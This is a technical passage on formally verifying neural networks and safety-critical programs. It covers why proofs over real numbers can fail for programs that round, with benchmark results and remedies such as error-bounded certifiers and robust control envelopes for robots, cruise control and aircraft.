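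Secrecy, however, can be correctly proved of a model and still fail in the program, even when every run of the program is also a run of the model. Suppose a clinic's booking system knows whether a patient has a certain disease, and the model allows it to offer any patient a morning or an afternoon appointment. An observer can't tell from the appointment time who is ill, because patients with and without the disease can get either time. If the actual program gives mornings to healthy patients and afternoons to ill ones, the model allows every one of its runs, but the appointment time reveals the diagnosis.

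McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* calls such properties "possibilistic" and says they fall outside the usual classification of requirements into safety (nothing bad happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). According to the later journal version, *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, refinement does not generally preserve them, nor does feedback, in which a component's output returns as its input. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that these properties are conditions on a whole set of runs, and a condition that is true of a set can be false of a subset.

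Some properties that compare runs do carry over from the abstraction to the system. For example, a lender may require that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature always get the same answer. If this holds for every pair of runs in the abstraction, it holds for every pair in the system, because the abstraction includes all of the system's runs. The clinic's property is not guaranteed to carry over because it requires another run to exist with the same appointment and a different diagnosis, and the system may not have that run.

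### How precise can an analysis be?

Low precision is partly a matter of effort, but some of it is unavoidable. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line. A network should give a positive output at 0 and a negative one at −2 and 2, and it should do the same for every number less than 1 away from each point. The function 1 − |x| meets this requirement, and a ReLU network can compute it as

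1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x between −r and r, interval analysis gives each ReLU term the range [0, r] and the output the range [1 − 2r, 1]. The output's true minimum is 1 − r. So interval analysis can prove the classification around 0 only for r below 0.5, although the classification is correct for every r below 1.

A different network might do better, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any size lets interval analysis prove every radius below 1. Any continuous function that meets the requirement must be 0 at −1 and at 1, where the sign changes. Their theorem implies that if a network gives the same output at two points, interval analysis of some region strictly between them produces a range that includes that output. Here the shared output is 0, so the range for some region inside the positive zone contains 0 and the proof fails.

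The barrier disappears if one fixes the radius in advance. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any positive error, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that error of the function's true range. For 1 − |x|, the theorem gives one network that intervals can verify at radius 0.99 and another at 0.999, but no single network that works for all radii below 1. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends this kind of result to networks that compute with floating-point numbers.

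Mirman and colleagues offer their theorems as an explanation for a gap in practice. In 2021, the best methods could certify about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly. The main theorem does not explain this gap well, because such tests use a fixed radius. Their other theorem does concern a fixed radius, but it covers networks with one hidden layer, and image classifiers have many. For instance, at radius 0.5, no one-layer network can provably classify nine points spaced 2 apart with alternating positive and negative labels, even though some classify them correctly.

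The triangle was exact for f, which has one input, but it is inexact for the maximum of two numbers. A network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle allows ReLU(x − y) to be as large as (x − y + 1)/2, so the bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every ReLU network for max(x, y) has such errors when the analysis treats each neuron separately. The result is surprising because the function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives its exact range.

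Treating neurons jointly gives an exact result for max(x, y), but not for every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which two hidden values can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), their midpoint. The rest of the network adds the two values' distances from 1. The true minimum of this sum is 1, but an analysis that handles one layer at a time has to allow (1, 1), so it cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output by a large enough number can make this error arbitrarily large.

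Analyzing several layers together does not remove the problem, because one can insert layers that do nothing between the two halves of the network. Mao and colleagues show that the analysis can fail even if it covers 99% of the layers at once. They call this the "universal convex barrier" and have formalized their proofs in Lean.

"Universal" is a little strong. *(DNN)²* (2026) builds on an exact convex formulation of the whole verification problem, which must be at least as hard to solve as verification. The paper solves a looser version and reports matching the exact answer in 95% of its test cases. Mao and colleagues prove that splitting also restores completeness. More precise bounds can reduce the number of parts, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that complete methods still take exponential time in the worst case.

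### Claiming less

When a proof fails for lack of precision, researchers can use a more precise analysis or prove a weaker claim, which usually takes less effort. For example, interval analysis of the network for 1 − |x| fails at radius 0.9 but succeeds at 0.4. The result at 0.4 is true, but someone who reads only that the network is "provably robust" will not know that the proof doesn't extend beyond that radius. Meng and colleagues warn that verification over a negligibly small range may misrepresent how robust a network is.

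Authors can also narrow the operating range. Suppose the corridor proof covers only distances from 5 to 10 metres and speeds up to 5 metres per second. With T = 1, the interval bounds then imply that p − v is never negative. But a robot that starts at 6 metres and drives at 4 metres per second is 2 metres from the obstacle after one cycle. That distance is outside the range the proof covers, and the next cycle could end in a collision. To cover unlimited time, the proof would also have to show that the robot stays within the range.

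Both theorems are sound, and both state their conditions in the formula. The work left out of the proofs is now part of the coverage premise, which requires somebody to show that the deployed system meets those conditions. That may be easy if a physical barrier keeps the robot out of the last 5 metres. If nothing does, the analysis is simpler because it excludes the distances at which a collision is most likely.

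The condition is much harder to notice when the concrete semantics omits behaviours. Chapman, in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, quotes the aviation standard DO-333, which accepts an analysis as formal only if it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". But whether a property is true depends on the chosen semantics. Smaragdakis (2016) observes that analyses proved sound for a restricted version of a programming language are typically unsound for the full language. The analyses of f have a similar restriction, because their concrete semantics uses exact real numbers, while a computer rounds.

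Some omissions are deliberate. *Static analysers*, which examine a program without running it, commonly ignore certain parts of a language. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto in *Communications of the ACM*, defends this practice. A well-known case is the JavaScript command eval, which runs a piece of text as program code. Unless an analyser can work out the text beforehand, the sound choice is to assume that eval might do anything, which can make the analysis too slow and its results too imprecise to use. A practical analyser may instead assume that eval does nothing. The manifesto calls tools "soundy" if they over-approximate most of a language and knowingly under-approximate a few features. Every realistic whole-program analyser its authors knew of made some unsound choices.

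The manifesto's defence is that many users can accept this. A bug finder that misses some bugs is still useful, and so is an editor that suggests most of the right completions. This is a good defence of bug finders, which the manifesto itself distinguishes from program verifiers. It does not work for a safety proof, because a single omitted behaviour could cause an accident.

The manifesto also asks researchers to state every unsound choice and measure its effect, for example by comparing an analyser's results with what programs do when they run. The manifesto reports that nearly every large JavaScript program uses eval, so a statement such as "sound except for eval" does not help much. An AI agent that writes code and runs it immediately relies on the same kind of feature, so an analyser that assumes eval does nothing could miss most of what the agent does.

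## Does a proof over real numbers hold for a program that rounds?

Rounding is harder to spot in a program's text than a command such as eval, because it happens in almost every line of arithmetic. Most proofs about neural networks leave it out, so the running network calculates a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Strictly speaking, the coverage premise then fails, because the running network can produce outputs that the model rules out. Whether this matters in practice depends mostly on how many bits the computer uses for each number and on who chose the network.

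### Floating-point numbers

A *floating-point number* is a number written in binary scientific notation. For example, 13 is 1.101 × 2³, since 1.101 in binary means 1 + ½ + ⅛. The format limits the number of digits and the size of the exponent. The 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits (bits), and the 64-bit format has 53. The main machine learning libraries use 32 bits by default, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025).

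Most processors follow the IEEE 754 standard, which requires them to round the exact result of every addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to a number the floating-point format can represent, normally the nearest one. If two are equally near, the processor takes the one whose last bit is 0.

Over the real numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it comes to 0. The 32-bit format contains every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. The sum 16,777,217 lies halfway between two numbers in the format, and the rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0. In 64-bit arithmetic the sum is exact and the result is 1, but the same error occurs with larger numbers. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (Monniaux, 2008) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 1 − 10²⁰, which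 comes to 0 in 64 bits.

The order of operations also matters. If the computer subtracts 2²⁴ before it adds 1, even 32-bit arithmetic gives 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, meaning (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and a formula over real numbers does not specify the order because it makes no difference for real numbers.

Real numbers also have no upper limit, while every computer number format has one. Monniaux recalls the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself on its first flight after its software tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer too small to hold it.

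### A rising function that falls

SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), is an activation function that some networks use because it takes less computation than a sigmoid. Over the real numbers, it always increases. Manino and colleagues, who built a benchmark for verifiers that examine a network's actual code, show that it does not always increase in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The computed value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but falls to about 0.93749994 at the third representable number above 15.

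Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000095 apart. Above 16 the gap is twice as wide, so x + 1 often has to be rounded even when x is exact.

| Input x | x + 1 after rounding | Computed SoftSign |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000095 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

In the second row the denominator is too small, which makes the result too large. In the last row the denominator is too large, which makes the result smaller than the exact value of about 0.93750001.

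Rounding can break an interval analysis that evaluates a function only at the two ends of an interval. This method is safe for ReLU, but not for SoftSign in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For inputs between 15 and 15.00000191, both ends give exactly 0.9375, but the one representable number between them gives 0.93750006, so the analysis misses an output. The theorem that SoftSign increases is correct over the real numbers, but the program computes a rounded version that does not always increase.

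### When a tiny error becomes a large one

Errors in the eighth digit are often harmless. Suppose the corridor robot is 1 metre from the obstacle, the cycle length T is 3 seconds, and the controller chooses the highest permitted speed, ⅓ metre per second. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.33333334, so the robot drives 30 nanometres too far. A program that checks the rule p − Tv ≥ 0 in 32-bit arithmetic will approve this speed, because 3 × 0.33333334 rounds to 1. The theorem p ≥ 0 is false for this robot, but the overshoot is too small to matter in practice.

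A rounding error becomes dangerous when a later step in the program treats two nearly equal numbers very differently. Monniaux describes a routine, adapted from code in a real safety-critical system, that converts any angle to the equivalent angle between −180 and 180 degrees. It calculates how many full turns to remove and subtracts 360 degrees for each. The routine is correct over the real numbers.

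Now let the input be the largest 64-bit number below 180. The routine adds 180 to find the distance from the lower limit, and the sum rounds to exactly 360. That counts as one full turn, so the routine subtracts 360 from the input and returns about −180.00000000000003, which is outside the permitted range. If the program then uses this angle to look up a value in a table, it can read whatever the computer has stored just before the table. The program may crash, or it may continue with a nonsensical number, which is about 2.8 × 10²⁹⁴ in one of Monniaux's examples.

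Only one input in the whole range triggers the fault. Monniaux estimates that a controller running the routine 100,000 times a second would meet it once in about 4,000 years. That is little comfort to a carmaker, since 400,000 such controllers would produce around 100 failures a year. In 32-bit arithmetic, where the gaps between numbers are wider, a single controller running the routine only 100 times a second would fail every two or three days. (Monniaux says twice a day, but the stated assumptions give the lower rate.)

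Testers had missed the fault because they tried the angles where the function jumps and angles slightly to either side, but not the adjacent floating-point numbers. Monniaux found it with ASTRÉE, a sound analyser that accounts for rounding. ASTRÉE could not confirm the range because the lower bound it computed was slightly below −180. Over-approximation often raises false alarms, and Monniaux first tried to prove that the code was correct. When that failed, Monniaux looked for a counterexample and found one.

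### The same program, different results

Whether the angle routine fails also depends on the *compiler*, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Older Intel processors calculated in 80-bit registers and rounded a number to 64 bits only when they moved it to memory. The compiler Monniaux used kept an intermediate result in a register when optimisation was on, and the routine returned the correct angle. The same source code failed with optimisation off. It also failed with optimisation on if the programmer added a line to print the intermediate result, because printing forced the number into memory.

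The registers could even change a variable's value without an assignment in the source code. In another of Monniaux's examples, a program checks that z is not zero, but a few lines later z is zero. In the register z was tiny but positive, and it became zero when the computer moved it to memory. Standard rules for proving programs correct assume that a condition on z stays true until the program assigns z a new value, so one could use them to prove that z is still nonzero, which is false.

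Newer PC processors have a different arithmetic unit that avoids the 80-bit registers, but Monniaux describes other causes that do not depend on them:

- Some processors can calculate ab + c in one step and round once, where separate instructions would round twice. The compiler usually decides which version to use.
- Compilers may rearrange a long sum so that the processor can do several additions at once. The C language standard forbids this, but at least one compiler did it by default.
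- IEEE 754, in the version Monniaux discusses, does not specify how to compute functions such as sine. For one large angle, chosen to expose the problem, two systems gave sines that differed by about 11%.

Deployed neural networks have similar problems. *TAO* (2025) lists three sources of variation between runs: sums whose order changes, software that merges several operations into one, and scheduling, which determines when each part of a calculation runs. Verifying the rounded program therefore requires knowing which rounded program will run, and a file that contains only the network's layers and weights does not specify that.

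### Rounding in the verifier

A verifier may also round, and its rounding can produce a false certificate even for a network that calculates exactly.

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if 3x − 1 > 0 and "no" otherwise. It answers "no" at x = 0 and at every input within ⅓ of it. A verifier that computes this distance in 32 bits reports 0.33333334. At x = 0.33333334, which is within the reported distance, 3x − 1 is about 0.00000003, so the exact answer is "yes" and the certificate is false. If the classifier also runs in 32 bits, the two errors cancel because 3x rounds to 1 and the answer stays "no", but if it runs in 64 bits, it answers "yes".

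Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for errors of this kind in certified distances. They moved an input almost exactly as far as the certificate allowed, in the direction most likely to change the answer, and then tried neighbouring floating-point numbers. They broke more than half of the certificates for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network. To get these rates, they measured the size of each change with ordinary software, which also rounds. When they instead required a guaranteed upper bound on the size, the rates were lower but still above zero.

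Jin and colleagues show that certifying a slightly smaller distance is not a sound fix for rounding error in general, because the verifier's error can grow with the number of input features and operations. Some of their attacks still worked after they subtracted 0.1 from the certified distance.

Rounding is a particular concern for complete verifiers because they are meant to give exact answers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* points out that their guarantee assumes a network with arbitrarily precise arithmetic and a reliable verifier. Many complete verifiers use solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* warns that these solvers may compromise soundness, and that few network verifiers rigorously account for their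 own rounding.

### Rounding in the network

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration with untampered networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, to resist small changes, and checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each classifier, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified and ran the network in five ways that are equivalent over the real numbers but use different hardware or algorithms, for a total of 320 cases.

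In each case they darkened the image until MIPVerify would only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer, and made tiny random adjustments to the result. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that the certificate covered but the running network classified differently.

The random adjustments work because rounding adds a kind of noise. Over the real numbers, a very small change to one pixel produces a proportionally small change in the output. But Jia and Rinard found that the computed output jumped up and down, even though no ReLU had switched between its two cases. If the network is close enough to a wrong answer, one of these jumps can make it give that answer.

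Of the 82 failures across the five ways of running the network, 32 came from one convolution algorithm, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, and 8 came from a simpler method on the same graphics card. So a certificate that holds for a network on one software library can fail for the same network on another.

Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so the 82 failures do not mean that a quarter of all certificates are wrong. The search might also have succeeded more often with a faster verifier, because MIPVerify ran out of time on some attempts.

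### An order that nobody has fixed

One remedy is to calculate with intervals and round outwards, so that each lower end goes down and each upper end goes up. In 32-bit floating point, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives the interval [16,777,216, 16,777,218] after the addition and [0, 2] after the subtraction. The final interval contains both the exact answer, 1, and the 0 that a computer gets when it rounds to the nearest representable number.

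But if the verifier subtracts first, it gets the interval [1, 1]. That interval is correct for the real numbers and for every program that also subtracts first. A program that works from left to right outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the exact real output, even though the verifier rounds. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain whatever the deployed program computes. Szász et al. show that interval analysis is sound for a known order of operations, but not for every order a deployment may use.

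They also planted faults in networks that appear only in certain environments, such as those with a particular order of operations or number of bits. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tested missed at least two of the faults. Because the faults were deliberate, the result does not show how often such failures happen by accident. It does mean that none of the ten could guarantee a network's behaviour in an environment the verifier had not modelled.

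Checking every order of addition separately is impractical. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, even if a + b and b + a count as the same. A neuron that takes a 28-by-28-pixel image as input adds 784 products. A verifier must either assume a fixed order, which the deployed program must then follow, or use a bound that holds for every order.

### Can imprecision absorb the rounding?

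Imprecision seems to give incomplete verifiers some accidental protection against rounding errors. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on their handwritten digits. It certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the darkened versions, which MIPVerify had certified. CROWN's over-approximation was too imprecise to certify inputs so close to the limit of robustness, so it avoided MIPVerify's false certifications. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN produce a false certification with a network they had designed for the purpose.

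Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how far this protection goes, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. It relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L that limits how quickly the network's output can change. The certifier takes the *margin*, which is how far the winning class is ahead of another class. Changing the input by a distance of at most ε can reduce the margin by at most Lε, so if

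margin > Lε

for every other class, no such change can alter the answer.

This certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and does all its own calculations with exact fractions, which eliminates rounding in the verifier but not in the network. The method is also conservative, because L has to cover the steepest change anywhere, and the network is usually much less steep near a given image. The unused part of the margin might therefore be enough to absorb the network's rounding.

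It isn't always enough. As ε gets smaller, so does Lε, but the rounding error does not shrink with it. Two inputs can be extremely close together and still produce outputs that differ by a whole rounding step. Murray looked for failures on three ordinary image classifiers and found them on all three, stopping after 30 for each. Every failure was a pair of inputs that the network classified differently, although the certifier had declared this impossible. The distances depended on the number format:

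| Number format | Largest relative error of one rounding (for numbers not too close to zero) | Distances at which Murray found false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In an ordinary image file, each pixel value is one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.004. That is about 2,000 times the largest distance in the 32-bit row. Researchers had evaluated the three classifiers at distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. Murray also searched at those distances, using real test images and changed images with ordinary pixel values, and found no false certificate. The search could have missed some, but the result fits the explanation that most images pass the check by a margin much larger than the possible rounding error.

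The 16-bit row is less reassuring, because its upper end is more than twice the smallest possible change to a pixel. Manino and colleagues note that specialised hardware may use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Evidence from 32-bit networks does not apply to such hardware.

Murray then altered the three classifiers to make their rounding errors much larger. The digit classifier's accuracy on test images barely changed, falling from 98.40% to 98.33%. At the usual distance of 0.3, the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within that distance that the running network classified differently. Murray refuted 204 and 370 certificates for the other two classifiers, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. These counts are minimums because the search does not find every failure. The certified images and the ones Murray found for them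 all had ordinary pixel values, so excluding unusual inputs would not have prevented these failures.

The theorems in the certifier's correctness proof are all correct, but they are about a network that calculates with real numbers. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered classifiers from ordinary ones by their rounding errors. Its certificates for ordinary 32-bit classifiers are probably right at the distances people care about, but that is because the rounding errors happen to be small, which the certifier never checks.

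That may be good enough for people who trained the network themselves and know how it will run, but not for somebody using a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source, which is the case Jia and Rinard describe. The supplier can choose weights that make the rounding errors large. A safety margin protects against this only if somebody has proved that the rounding error cannot exceed it. Murray proves this for a repaired version of the certifier, which rejected all of the false certificates.

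## Can the machine's arithmetic be put into the proof, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried four ways to make a proof cover a program that rounds. One is to prove a limit on the rounding error and subtract it from the network's margin, as Murray's repaired certifier does. The others are to analyse the program's code bit by bit, to redesign the system so that small errors do no harm, and to write one definition of the network that serves both the proof and the program. The four methods differ widely in how much work they take and in which assumptions about the machine remain.

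### Subtracting the rounding error

The original certifier approves an image if the winning class's margin is greater than Lε. Increasing L would not make this check safe, because rounding errors do not shrink with the distance ε. Murray therefore keeps the real-number network's L and accounts for rounding separately.

Suppose the running network computes a margin of M for the image x, and let x′ be any input within distance ε that the number format can represent. The proof has three steps:

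1. Over the real numbers, the margin at x is at least M − E₁, where E₁ is the most that rounding can change the margin at x.
2. The real-number margin at x′ is lower by at most Lε, so it is at least M − E₁ − Lε.
3. The running network also rounds at x′. Its margin there is at least M − E₁ − Lε − E₂, where E₂ covers the rounding at every input within ε of x.

If the last number is positive for every competing class, the running network assigns x′ the same class as x. For example, if M is 1, Lε is 0.9 and each error bound is 0.02, 0.06 remains and the certifier approves the image. If each error bound is 0.06, the result is −0.02 and the certifier rejects the image, although the margin M still exceeds Lε.

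To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier works through the network layer by layer. The error starts at zero because the network does not round its input. Each layer can multiply the incoming error by little more than its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector. The layer also adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. For a sum of n products, the new error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. With 784 products, this factor is about 0.005% in 32-bit arithmetic and 47% in 16-bit arithmetic. This limit holds whatever order the program adds the products in.

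These limits hold only if no result *overflows*, that is, exceeds the largest number in the format. To rule that out, the certifier needs a bound on the size of the numbers entering a layer, which depends on the error so far. It therefore alternates between bounding the error and ruling out overflow. The error bound for one layer shows that the next layer cannot overflow, which justifies the error bound for that next layer.

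The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the certifier approves for six classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Test data | Rounding ignored | Rounding subtracted | Bounds tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
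| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from larger inputs and a smaller certified distance. The size of the network doesn't explain it, since the classifier for 62 kinds of character has the same architecture and loses little. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and as a vector it is nearly three times as long as a typical character image, which leads to more rounding error. The certified distance for CIFAR-10 is also less than half that for the characters, which makes Lε smaller. As a result, the average allowance for rounding is slightly larger than Lε on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of Lε on the characters.

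E₁ and E₂ are worst-case figures, and the last column shows the result of tightening them. Before deployment, the user can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how far the two runs differ at x. That difference plus a small bound on the 64-bit run's error gives a tighter E₁. The same run gives the actual size of the numbers in each layer, which tightens E₂.

All this takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of the spectral norms. For CIFAR-10, that calculation used to take tens of hours with exact fractions. Murray does most of it in 64-bit arithmetic, tracks the rounding error, and gets almost identical bounds in 19.5 seconds.

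ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, also accounts for the network's rounding, and Murray knows of no other public tool that does so for networks of this size. Its own 32-bit mode certifies almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers. Murray then altered ERAN to undercount the rounding, which should let it certify more images. On four of the classifiers, this version still kept only 1.3% to 70% of the correctly classified images that it certified when rounding was ignored. Murray's certifier, with measurements, kept 76.6% to 99.5% on the same four. ERAN adds an allowance for each multiplication, and these allowances compound through the network. It also took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card.

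The comparison is somewhat uneven. All of the networks were trained for certificates based on Lipschitz constants, which suits Murray's method, but ERAN had to cover a smaller set of changes to each image.

In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool certifies any images. Murray's certifier also certifies no images for the three classifiers with deliberately enlarged rounding errors. This protects a buyer from a dishonest supplier, but the certifier also rejects any robust predictions those networks make.

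### Checking the code bit by bit

An error bound treats rounding as noise of limited size. A *software verifier* analyses the program's instructions, so its formula can contain exactly the rounding that the program performs. Every number has finitely many bits, so the problem is decidable once the program's length has a limit, but the formulas are very large. A weight times an input is a single linear term for a real-number verifier, but a circuit with thousands of logic gates for a bit-level one.

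NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the benchmark that includes the SoftSign example, tests how well this works. Manino and colleagues collected 912 short C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property, and they recorded in advance whether it holds. For functions of one 32-bit number, they found this out by trying every possible input. They also built networks from logic puzzles with known answers. For 125 properties of networks taken from a competition, however, they had to rely on verifiers that assume real numbers.

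Eight software verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier returned the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. It returned no answer for the rest because it ran out of time or memory or did not support some function in the code.

The success rate fell quickly as the programs grew. The average verifier was right on 42% of the programs with a single network layer of at most ten inputs, but on less than 10% in every category of complete networks. It was right on 3% of the networks trained by reinforcement learning, which have layers of 64 to 256 neurons.

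Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms. The other ten are worse for safety because the verifier reported a false property as proved. All ten came from PeSCo, which gave only 34 "safe" verdicts in total. The most productive tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers but also raised 121 false alarms.

Functions such as the exponential cause many of the errors, because C leaves the details of their rounding to the library. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one such library, nearly all of CBMC's errors on the affected programs disappeared. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave many more answers with this code, but most of their answers were wrong.

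A tool's good record in one version is weak evidence about the next version. Among the tools that gave no wrong answers, ESBMC, which the authors help to develop, gave the most correct ones, 162. But an earlier version had given 295 wrong answers on the same benchmark, and the first edition of NeuroCodeBench exposed a previously unnoticed mistake in one of its general proof methods. The 2025 version solved 231 programs and got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

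### Arithmetic that suits the logic

If floating-point arithmetic is too hard to analyse, engineers can use simpler arithmetic. A *quantized* network stores its numbers in fewer bits, often in *fixed-point* format, where every number is a multiple of the same small unit, such as 1/256. Addition is exact unless the result is too large to store, so the order of additions no longer matters. Multiplication still rounds, but bit-vector logic can express the whole calculation with ordinary integer operations.

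However, Teuber and colleagues point out that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, regardless of how long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much more. So in the worst case, a network with a few bits per number may be harder to verify than its idealized real-number version, for which verification is NP-complete. The extra difficulty presumably comes from formulas that state the number of bits as a numeral, because writing out every bit brings the problem back into NP.

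Robots pose a further obstacle. Their controllers compute in bits, but their motion is continuous and described by polynomial formulas over real numbers, which the bit-vector tools cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues avoid this by proving over the real numbers that the robot stays safe if its controller is wrong by at most δ, and then generating fixed-point code with an error below δ.

### When a safety margin only delays the crash

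The first half of this plan fails for the corridor robot. At the obstacle, its rule (v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0) allows only v = 0, so any forward error causes a collision.

Stopping earlier does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot stops 1 centimetre short of the obstacle, but an error in its speed makes it creep forward 0.1 millimetres every cycle. The rule forbids reversing, so the robot cannot recover the lost distance. After 100 cycles, or ten seconds at ten cycles per second, the margin is gone, and the robot hits the obstacle in the next cycle.

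Teuber and colleagues repair the rule by allowing negative speeds and requiring

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0.

At the obstacle this means v ≤ −δ, so the controller has to command a slow retreat. At worst, the error cancels the retreat and the robot stands still.

To test other rules, they describe the situation as a game. The underlying logic calls the players Demon and Angel, and here Demon is the good player and Angel the bad one. Demon chooses the control action, and Angel chooses how the surroundings behave and the errors in sensing, calculation and movement. A control envelope is *robust* if Demon can keep the system safe whatever Angel does.

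No algorithm can decide such games in general, but Teuber and colleagues prove that a simpler condition is sufficient. For every state that satisfies the loop invariant and every possible sensor error, the rule must permit some action that it would still permit after any possible error in the output. This condition is a formula of polynomial arithmetic, so an algorithm can decide it. A robust rule can occasionally fail the condition, if the only problem occurs in a state that the system never reaches.

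For the reversing robot with a top speed of V in both directions, the condition holds if δ is at most V/2. At the obstacle, the range of possible actual speeds is 2δ wide and has to fit between −V and 0. Without any errors, the condition requires only that the rule always leave the robot at least one permitted action, so it also excludes rules that are safe only because the controller gets stuck.

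A second condition is the same except that it replaces "some action" with the action a particular network chooses. If a rule is not robust, no network can meet the second condition, so engineers can test the rule first to find out whether to change the network or the rule.

The robot's controller in their example computes a speed v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10) from the measured distance p, with T = 1 and errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed. The hardest case is when the robot is at the obstacle but its sensor reports a distance of 0.25. The controller then computes a speed of −0.256. Adding the worst speed error of 0.25 gives −0.006, so the robot still backs away.

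They then used Daisy, a tool that generates fixed-point code and calculates a guaranteed limit on its rounding error. A 32-bit version of the controller had a rounding error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 clock cycles. Because the proof allows an error of up to 0.25, Daisy could produce a version with at most 17 bits per number, which took 30 cycles. But if rounding uses the whole 0.25, there is no room left for errors from inaccurate motors.

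### Cruise control and aircraft

Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind another. An earlier paper had proved a control envelope safe and verified a network against it. That envelope was not robust, because it let the car get so close to the one in front that only maximum braking would prevent a crash. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved the new version safe and robust. The existing network, which has 256 ReLU neurons and more than 12,000 parameters, satisfied the revised envelope with an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration.

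A second cruise controller chooses among full braking, constant speed and full acceleration. Even a tiny error changes the decision for inputs near the boundary between two actions, so the proof has to show that the changed decision is still safe. The network passed with an error of up to 0.01 in its outputs.

The last example is a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Its full set of networks is unsafe even with exact arithmetic, but earlier work had proved safe the two networks used when the pilot's current instruction is "do not climb" or "do not descend". Both remained safe with small errors, though they needed 42-bit numbers.

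| Network | Verification without errors | Verification with errors | Generating the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 19 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.7 hours |
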